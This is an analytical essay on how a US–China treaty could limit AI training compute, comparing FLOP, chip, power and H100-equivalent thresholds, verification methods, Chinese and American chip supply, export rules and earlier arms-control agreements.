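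The limits are very low by current standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would prohibit training either model again. The reference job is 100 times over the limit. The drafters chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement.

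A developer planning a run in the monitored range must submit its code, data and estimated FLOP to a technical body set up by the member states. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. The technical body can then ask for copies of the model at set points and pause the training if it finds something alarming. It can also authorise specialised runs, such as those for medical purposes. Each government thus gets a veto over the other's medium-sized training runs, whichever chips they use.

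*Article II*, from a version of the treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines post-training to include any training of a model that existed before the treaty, so developers could keep their current models but refine them only lightly. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs reach 10^23 FLOP in about five days.

Under the definition of FLOP, inspectors count either the operations in the format used or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. An FP8 operation therefore counts as one, although it is less work than an FP16 operation, and a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two. An American developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 can finish in half the time but gets no extra training under the limit.

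The rule may still put a small burden on developers whose chips are short of memory, because they may have to recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. *Article II* counts the operations done, which seems to include these recalculations. Recalculating everything adds about two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six, so a developer who did this would reach the limit after three quarters as much useful arithmetic. Sun and colleagues' large run on Ascends came close to recalculating everything, though developers with Nvidia chips use the same technique. Negotiators could remove the burden by counting only the arithmetic that the model requires.

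### Equal FLOP and unequal models

Two models with the same training FLOP can differ greatly in capability because developers use different algorithms and data. Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some of them advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, that total includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not simply move the computation to a later stage of training.

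According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. The company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. By the same reasoning, a FLOP limit favours whichever country has the better algorithms. That could be the United States, whose leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, or China, where chip shortages have given developers a strong reason to use compute efficiently.

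The limit also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training as well as training itself. A published algorithm helps developers in both countries, unlike an improvement in chips.

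### From chips to H100-equivalents

The ban covers training runs, but inspectors also need to know which clusters to watch. For this purpose, *Article II* defines one H100-equivalent as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. The formula comes from US export controls:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its rated speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits, so an H100 rated at 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits has a TPP of 15,840. The same figure can be calculated as 2 × 495 × 16, because the chip does 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second and each step counts as two operations. The threshold for a monitored cluster is 16 times the H100's TPP, or 253,440. *Article II* notes that this is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

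Multiplying by the number of bits is meant to make formats comparable. If a chip runs twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, both formats give the same score. The table applies the formula to the ratings given earlier.

| Chip | TPP in BF16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 | Chips that cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | – | 17 |
| B200, as used in GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 7 |
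| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 5 in FP4, otherwise 8 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 4 in BF16, otherwise 2 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,480 | – | – | 21 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,800 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 29 in BF16, otherwise 32 |

Published comparisons fit these scores reasonably well. TrendForce reports an estimate that the best American chips have about five times the TPP of the best Chinese ones. The B300's highest score is 4.3 times that of the 910C and 6.1 times that of the 950DT. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* also notes that the 950DT has a lower score than the older 910C.

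The limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters is so low that almost any serious AI hardware in either country exceeds it. A GB200 NVL72 rack is equivalent to about 182 H100s and a CloudMatrix 384 to about 303. A cluster of 16 H100s, running in a 16-bit format at 30% utilisation, would need 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost seven years to reach 10^24. With FP8 and 50% utilisation, it would need about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. Nobody is likely to complete a prohibited run on such a cluster by accident, and an error of 20% or even 50% in converting chips to H100-equivalents would do little harm.

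Negotiators could also set a much higher limit in H100-equivalents. A ceiling of 20,000 would allow about 7,900 B200s or 25,400 Ascend 910Cs. At equal utilisation in BF16, either cluster would do about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore removes most of the bias of a plain chip count. At this scale, however, negotiators would have reason to dispute the conversion rate between chips.

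### Where the conversion fails

The two parts of the draft's definition give different values for a Rubin, which is 4.0 H100-equivalents by its FP16 speed but 8.8 by its best TPP. TPP multiplies speed by bit length to offset the higher speeds of shorter formats. Nvidia has improved its chips most in those formats, so the multiplication no longer fully offsets the difference.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents differently, dividing a chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method to estimate Chinese capacity. Numbers from these sources are not interchangeable with the treaty's. For example, a B300 is 2.3 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method but 3.4 by the chip's highest TPP.

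The choice of method can shift the balance between the two countries by more than a factor of two. The table shows what a ceiling of 20,000 H100-equivalents would allow.

| How the treaty rates a chip | Rubins allowed | 950DTs allowed | BF16 speed, Rubin and 950DT (PFLOP/s) | FP8 speed, Rubin and 950DT (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 4,950 | 36,000 | 19,800 and 19,800 | 86,600 and 36,000 |
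| Highest TPP in any format | 2,260 | 36,000 | 9,100 and 19,800 | 39,600 and 36,000 |
| 8-bit speed | 2,260 | 39,600 | 9,100 and 21,800 | 39,600 and 39,600 |

No method gives equal results in both formats. If the treaty used 16-bit speed, American developers could switch to FP8 and get 2.4 times as much computing power as Chinese developers. If it used 8-bit speed, American developers who needed BF16 would have less than half as much computing power as Chinese developers. Since developers choose their own format, and FP8 training already works for DeepSeek, the 8-bit method seems the fairest for the newest chips.

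It is less fair to owners of the 910C. The chip doesn't support FP8 natively, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that DeepSeek has run its models on it in INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers. Epoch AI's method accepts INT8 speed. A treaty that did the same could credit the 910C with a speed its owner can use to run models but can't readily use to train them.

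Experts also disagree on how many Chinese chips equal one American chip. Tech Buzz China estimates that one Blackwell chip equals 4.5 to 5.1 chips from Huawei's 950 series, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, uses a ratio of four to one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, though its rated 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's. One percentage can't describe every kind of work, but a treaty that used the rated figure might overstate Chinese developers' computing power by about 30%.

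Memory bandwidth, which TPP ignores, however favors Huawei's newest training chip, the 950DT. By the 8-bit method, it has 7.9 TB/s per H100-equivalent, compared with 3.2 for the B200 and 2.5 for Rubin. A Chinese cluster with the same official capacity as an American one could therefore be considerably better at running models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) compares chips for this work by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. Using that measure, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The capacity to run models also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate large numbers of answers.

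The unit also ignores network performance. The draft adds up the scores of all the chips in a cluster, whether they exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes per second or at little more than three. A Chinese cluster needs more chips to reach a given official capacity, which means more communication between them. This is one reason why the gap in real training is probably 10% to 20% wider than the ratings imply. Regulators could correct for utilisation, but they would have to rely on developers' own measurements.

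### How inspectors could check a FLOP count

Nobody can count FLOP from outside a data centre, so inspectors have to establish that the declared runs are what the developer says they are, that the known data centres ran nothing else, and that no large data centre is missing from the list. Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly.

Suppose a Chinese developer declares a model with 20 billion active parameters trained on 8.3 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 10^24 FLOP (six times the product of those two numbers), which is right at the limit. On Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilisation, this should occupy about 495 chips for 100 days. If the records show 990 chips running for that long, half the computing power is unexplained.

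The records could begin with the developer's own logs. Larsen and Dean propose a disclosure scheme in which AI companies would log each job's chip type, chip-hours, code and data, then convert the hours to a common unit. The companies would also publish their conversion ratios and descriptions of a random sample of projects. Larsen and Dean consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%.

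An error of 6% is far too large for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, though it may be tolerable when the aim is to slow an industry down. A company with 100,000 H100s can do about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 30% utilisation in a 16-bit format. Six per cent of that is enough for 56 training runs at the treaty's limit.

Chips could keep their own logs, which would be harder for a dishonest operator to falsify. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features. But the United States would have to trust logs from Huawei-designed chips, and China would have to trust logs from Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues describe the security challenges as severe and say that operators may have to replace insecure chips.

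Inspectors could also repeat part of a run. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the inspectors choose an interval between two copies at random. A trusted computer then repeats the training from the first copy to check that it produces the next. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 10^22 FLOP, or 24 days on 16 H100s. The computer needs a location that both governments can secure. It would probably also need Ascend chips to check Chinese runs, because different chips round numbers differently and the small differences accumulate.

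Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through and compare it with the declared work. Operators could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest require redesigned hardware.

| Method | Maturity | Access it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Declared runs and outside audits | Detailed proposals, with known loopholes | Company logs, code and descriptions of data |
| Chip logs | Some features common; secure versions need research | Trust in the rival's chip designs, and perhaps new chips |
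| Re-running samples | Unsolved technical problems | Saved models, code and data, and a jointly secured computer |
| Network monitoring | Some retrofits possible; analysis needs research | Devices on the links between chips |
| Resident inspectors | Familiar from arms control | Continuous physical access to data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready to use; effectiveness uncertain | Staff who can speak without fear of their own government |

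The technical methods all depend on knowing how much work a cluster could have done. If inspectors believe Ascends can reach only 25% utilisation when the real figure is 40%, a developer can declare 25% and use the rest secretly. On a cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, the size China Telecom used, that would hide about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or eight times the treaty's limit. There is less public experience with Huawei's chips than with Nvidia's, so inspectors are more likely to make this mistake in China. Power meters would help, because chips usually draw more electricity when they do more computation, but Baker and colleagues list the link between a workload, its best possible utilisation and its power use as an open research problem.

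To enforce MIRI's draft, inspectors would also have to catch much smaller training runs than the ones Baker and colleagues designed their methods for. Those methods are meant for thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 30% utilisation would do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what the draft allows.

To compensate, the drafters would give inspectors physical access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that inspectors can't verify what chips are doing without knowing where they are, since an owner could refuse to install new monitoring software. Inspectors would start by finding out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. If they couldn't verify a facility's chips, the facility would have to shut down. To protect secrets, they could review code and data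 on the premises and take nothing away.

Access on this scale has been hard to negotiate before. The 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks, according to *War on the Rocks*. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available methods vary in maturity and that the two countries need more research and testing to find arrangements both can accept.

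### Evenness and visibility

The limits that treat the two countries most evenly are the hardest for a rival to observe.

| What the limit counts | Units for the reference job, Ascend 910C ÷ B200 | What a rival can learn without access |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.2 | A rough number, if it knows the type |
| Power | 2.3 | Usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.0 on paper, about 1.1 to 1.2 in real training | An estimate from power and the likely type of chip |
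| Training FLOP | 1.0 | The most a site could have done |

The earlier example of a Chinese site shows how uncertain the last estimate is. American analysts put the site's computing equipment at 82 MW, of which the AI systems draw about 72 MW. If those are CloudMatrix systems, in 100 days the site could perform 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation or 2 × 10^26 at 60%. If they are smuggled GB200s, the figure at 60% rises to 4.6 × 10^26. Allowing for the usual error in the power estimate, the range is about 5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26. The training total could also be zero, because the site may only be running a chatbot.

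A government could still announce a trigger of 10^26 FLOP, but without inspectors or spies it would in practice be monitoring power use and guessing which chips were running. That guess would bring back the hardware differences that a FLOP limit is supposed to remove.

Outsiders struggle to estimate training compute even when the developer is a heavily studied American company. Laboratories usually keep their training totals secret, and McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated Claude's, according to IT之家. If a government uses a FLOP limit as a trigger for action, an overestimate could lead it to sabotage a project that never reached the limit.

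A FLOP limit therefore works better in a treaty than as a trigger, particularly when the limit is low. A cluster of 20,000 B200s that legally runs existing models could switch to training and pass 10^24 FLOP in about 19 hours. The same number of Ascend 910Cs would take two and a half days. Satellite images would show the same buildings giving off about as much heat as before, so only people or devices inside could raise the alarm in time. MIRI proposes putting inspectors in declared facilities and having American and Chinese intelligence agencies search for undeclared ones.

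## Which country reaches a limit first

A Chinese developer with Ascends uses up a chip or power limit faster than an American developer doing the same work. It reaches the limit first only if its project is close enough in size to the American one. If a Chinese cluster needs r times as many chips or megawatts for the same computing power, then:

Chinese units ÷ American units = (Chinese capacity ÷ American capacity) × r

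The table applies the 7% ratio between Huawei's Horinger site and SpaceX's Colossus 2 to two clusters built from the chips named in each row.

| What the limit counts | r | Chinese units as a share of American units | Relative capacity above which China reaches the limit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents or training FLOP | 1.0 | 7% | 100% |
| Power, CloudMatrix and GB200 | 2.3 | 16% | 43% |
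| Chips, 910C and B200 | 3.2 | 22% | 31% |
| Chips, 950DT and Rubin, BF16 | 7.3 | 51% | 14% |
| Chips, 950DT and Rubin, FP8 | 17.5 | 123% | 6% |

With 2025 hardware, the American cluster reaches every kind of limit first, by a wide margin. With the newest chips, the Chinese cluster could reach a limit on the number of chips first. A cluster of 950DTs with 7% of a Rubin cluster's FP8 capacity would contain more chips than the Rubin cluster.

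### What the chipmakers produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed for every chip except the 910C, for which it uses 16-bit speed.

Epoch AI's analysts based the Huawei estimate on memory, the scarcest part. They estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which chips it could use that memory in. The last column uses their conversion method.

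| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably domestic | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Domestic HBM | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About 43% of Huawei's computing power for the year depends on foreign memory. The smuggled share is the weakest part of the estimate, because the analysts inferred it from unusually high revenue at two companies that distribute Samsung memory. They call the result highly speculative. The total is better supported, because the Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Across Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's computing power is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

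Huawei's and Nvidia's output differs from their countries' total supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents for all Chinese chipmakers. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding, but they compete with Huawei for domestic HBM. Nvidia sells to customers around the world, so the United States does not get all 23 million, but American companies also use large numbers of chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD.

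Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia could make nearly 100 million. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11 million. An optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12 to 18 million. A limit on national totals set near the American level would therefore restrain only the United States for the rest of the decade, whatever unit it used.

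### Nvidia chips in Chinese hands

The comparisons between Ascends and Blackwells assume that Chinese developers use domestic chips, but many don't. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Once Nvidia's legal sales are added, domestic chips probably provide less than half.

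China's legal stock of AI chips is large but mostly slow. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, forecast that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. The Chinese total included 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold before a 2023 ban, and 1.9 million weaker chips, chiefly the H20. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed, so 1.9 million of them equal fewer than 300,000 H100s. The other 1.9 million were Huawei Ascends made in 2024 and 2025. The Ascend figure was probably too high, because Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000.

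Smuggling has brought faster chips into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reported that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up there. That is roughly 1.2 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips and whether the figure includes cooling. This is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, although the smuggled chips presumably accumulated over several years.

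Other evidence supports this conclusion. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a trade worth billions of dollars. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. Those signs do not show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad, and black-market sellers have good reason to keep their volumes secret. The exact share is uncertain, but this evidence is hard to reconcile with a Chinese industry that runs mainly on Ascends.

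Licensed sales have added much less. On 15 January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm, exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, submit to third-party testing in the United States, and meet rules on customer identity and remote access.

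Beijing had also discouraged purchases of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers, and relented only in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would have to state how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the change as a temporary measure to ease a shortage of training capacity, and thought China still aimed for self-sufficiency.

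In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). US licences appear to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of the chips must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The 20,000 delivered by August equal about 2% of Huawei's output for the year, and the full 200,000 would equal 23%.

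### Renting abroad and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and for years this was legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Malaysian data centre could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that were illegal to ship to that company.

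According to Grunewald, the rental company Megaspeed, which is nominally Singaporean but has close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. That sum would buy about 115,000 B300 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, ignoring the cost of other server parts. The US government also suspects Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China.

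Some Chinese companies may have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries instead of renting them. Quartz (2026) cites reports that subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia might have obtained Blackwell chips without licences. Amid these reports, BIS stated in May 2026 that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

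Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS began to map legal chip rentals in August, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to them. Nvidia acted before the government did. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that by early November the company was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners.

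The government's own rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000.
- Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between sites.
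- A data centre that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American companies.

The rule is a working example of a compute threshold that applies to one country. Its limit is about 760 H100s (at 15,840 TPP each), 300 B200s or 86 Rubins. Running in a 16-bit format at 30% utilisation, that much hardware performs about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and would need 14 years to finish the reference job. A Chinese company can still rent enough hardware for small experiments without anyone needing a licence, but not enough to train a leading model.

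How much the rule reduces Chinese computing power will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how well it detects evasion. Chinese companies are taking the rule seriously. Alibaba has warned that it could affect some overseas data centre plans, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

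### What a mixed fleet does to the ratios

The more Nvidia chips a Chinese fleet contains, the less a chip or power limit disadvantages it. The table compares several fleets with an all-Blackwell American fleet of equal 16-bit computing power. "Half" means half the computing power, and the power figures assume 1.2 kW per H200.

| Chinese fleet | Chips, relative to B200s | Power, relative to GB200s |
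|---|---|---|
| All 910C | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Half 910C, half H200 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Half 910C, half B200 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| All B200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Smuggled or rented Blackwells make a large difference to a chip count, but licensed H200s make little, because an H200 is only about a quarter faster than a 910C in 16-bit formats.

These averages are relevant to a limit on a country's total. A limit on each cluster depends instead on the hardware in the largest clusters, and developers usually fill a training cluster with a single type of chip. Under a 20,000-chip limit, a Chinese company with 20,000 smuggled B200s could do as much as an American company could. The limit would also make smuggling more attractive, because a company at the limit could not make up for slower chips by adding more of them. In a cluster limited to 50,000 chips, replacing Ascend 910Cs with B200s raises the speed from 39,000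 to 125,000 PFLOP/s.

It is also unclear whose limit rented chips should count towards. If a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in a Singaporean company's data centre in Malaysia, a limit based on territory would count the cluster towards neither the United States nor China. A limit based on the user's nationality would count it towards China, but inspectors would then need customer records from every cloud company in the world.

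American policy also changes the ratios, and it changed often in 2026. On 12 January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Three days later the Commerce Department eased restrictions on H200 sales. By November, during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, it was restricting chip rentals worldwide.

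If the November rule works and smuggling slows, Chinese developers will have to rely more on Ascends, and their chip disadvantage will move back towards 3.2 or, for the newest models, 7.3. If Washington licensed Blackwells for China, the disadvantage could largely disappear. The same fixed limit on chips would be stricter for China in the first case than in the second, so Washington could in effect tighten or loosen China's limit through its export rules without renegotiating the treaty.

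### Enough chips in one place

National totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one project for one laboratory to match the leading American ones, and that it can do this with fewer chips than the United States has, much as a nuclear power can deter a rival with fewer warheads. CSIS used xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis as its benchmark. It judged that China could already match that cluster and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips.

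Production estimates for 2026 support the lower figure. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 127,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 30% of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip. Matching 500,000 would take every 910C and 950DT that Huawei makes that year, leaving only the 950PR, whose slow memory makes it poorly suited to training. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, the AI systems alone in this larger cluster would draw roughly 920 MW. CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at energy-intensive sites such as aluminium smelters, but very few factories use enough electricity to hide one this large.

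China may have two or three times 500,000 H100-equivalents if smuggled chips are counted. But the smuggled chips belong to many owners, so 500,000 is harder to reach than it looks. Beijing would have to take them from companies that obtained them illegally and now use them to serve customers.

So far, China does not seem to have concentrated its chips to this degree. The 100,000 domestic cards in the Zhengzhou supercluster would equal 50,000 H100s if each card matched a 950DT, or 79,000 if each matched a 910C. China Telecom's Xing4 run used far fewer chips.

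China's main effort to centralise computing, the National Unified Computing Power Network, links sites across the country. Its target was 300 exaflops (300,000 PFLOP/s) by 2025. CSIS calculates that the leading American laboratories had about 30 times that much computing power in H100s alone by the end of 2024. That figure assumes each H100 runs at 4 PFLOP/s, its advertised speed for 8-bit arithmetic when it can skip zeros. If the Chinese target refers to ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio is closer to seven. In either case, a network of scattered sites is much less useful for training one model than a single cluster of the same total speed.

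The concentration argument nevertheless looks stronger in late 2026 than the gap between the largest clusters suggests, because training a leading model does not require the largest cluster. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computation than the reference job, which would occupy 12% to 14% of the 910Cs that Huawei makes in 2026, a share that China can spare for one project.

A Chinese laboratory that used all its chips for one training run would still be at a disadvantage in finding out what to train. American laboratories also use chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers, and the Chinese laboratory could do little of this. The efficient methods behind Anthropic's models may have taken a great deal of computing power to discover. Concentrating chips could therefore give China one model near the frontier while the rest of its industry fell behind.

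A cap on each country's total compute would not address the main concern, because a country could stay far below the cap and still put 50,000 chips into one dangerous project. Only a limit on each cluster or training run would address such a project directly.

### Three levels for the same limit

To see which country a cluster limit restrains, suppose that the largest American cluster has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and the largest Chinese cluster has 70,000. These sizes are assumptions, but they preserve the 7% ratio, and the Chinese figure is within the possible range for Zhengzhou. The table counts in H100-equivalents, so the choice of unit disadvantages neither country.

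| | 20,000 (below both) | 200,000 (between them) | 2,000,000 (above both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cluster | Removes 980,000 | Removes 800,000 | Room for 1,000,000 more |
| Chinese cluster | Removes 50,000 | Room for 130,000 more | Room for 1,930,000 more |
| American lead at once | None | 2.9 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| American lead with both at the limit | None | None | None |
| Reference job at the limit | 195 days | 20 days | 2 days |

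A limit of 20,000 restrains both countries. The American company gives up 98% of its cluster and the Chinese company gives up 71%. This removes the American lead in the largest single run but not in total computing power, because the American company could divide its chips into 50 legal clusters, while the Chinese company could fill three, with some left over. Unless the agreement also capped the total, the American company could run far more experiments and serve far more customers.

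Under a limit of 200,000, only the American operator would have to remove chips. The Chinese operator could add about 165,000 more 910Cs before reaching the limit, or 38% of Huawei's 2026 output of the chip. If the Chinese government were willing to send that many to one site, the American lead could disappear in about a year, and the American government would be accepting a freeze while its rival caught up.

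The same threshold makes a poor deterrence trigger. The American cluster is already five times over it, so Beijing would have to threaten a data centre it had tolerated for some time, which would make the threat less believable. Washington could more believably threaten a future Chinese cluster of that size. A shared trigger set between the two countries' current levels therefore deters only the country that is behind.

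A limit of 2,000,000 would restrain no one on the first day. Google's Omaha site is due to grow about 2.1-fold a year, and at that rate the American cluster would reach the limit in about 11 months. The Chinese operator would need about 2.5 million 910Cs to reach it, well over Huawei's total output of Ascend chips in 2026. At Huawei's 2028 rate with domestic memory, making that many would take the company's entire production for about two years. The American lead would widen until the limit stopped American growth, reaching 29 to 1 if the Chinese cluster had not grown, and would then narrow slowly. This limit, too, would restrain only the United States for several years.

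If the limit counts chips instead, the American side keeps part of its lead. The assumed American cluster has about 396,000 B200s and the Chinese one about 89,000 Ascend 910Cs. Under a limit of 200,000 chips, the American operator still has to remove almost half of its chips, and the Chinese operator can still more than double its own. But when both have 200,000 chips, the American cluster has about 505,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese one 158,000. This lead of 3.2 to 1 lasts as long as neither operator changes its hardware. Replacing the B200s with Rubins would widen it to 5.1 to 1 in BF16.

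## Unequal limits in earlier arms control

Rival governments have signed several agreements that set different limits for each side. The five in the table cover warships, missiles, centrifuges and nuclear weapons. Only the last is still in force.

| Agreement | What it counted | The unequal numbers | What the side with the worse terms got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tons of warship | 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan | A freeze on most American and British bases in the western Pacific |
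| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | 1,710 American, about 2,358 Soviet | A free hand in warheads and bombers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles destroyed, none left on either side | Removal of American missiles that could reach Soviet territory |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Centrifuges, by model | 5,060 enriching uranium in Iran, no limit for the other parties | Relief from sanctions |
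| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States with nuclear weapons | Five may have them, all other members may not | Access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament |

### Tons and naval bases

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. They then signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that capped the total weight of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3 (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It set the same ratio for aircraft carriers, allowing the two larger navies 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000.

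American negotiators based the ratio on the fleets already built or under construction. Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%, because they expected to fight the American fleet in one decisive battle in the western Pacific and doubted they could win it with less. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, demanded a freeze on Pacific fortifications to compensate for the lower ratio.

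He got most of it. The United States could still strengthen its defences in Hawaii but not in Guam or the Philippines, so its fleet would have had to fight thousands of kilometres from its nearest well-defended base. Britain agreed not to strengthen Hong Kong but could still fortify Singapore, because the restriction began at 110° east and Singapore lies just west of that line.

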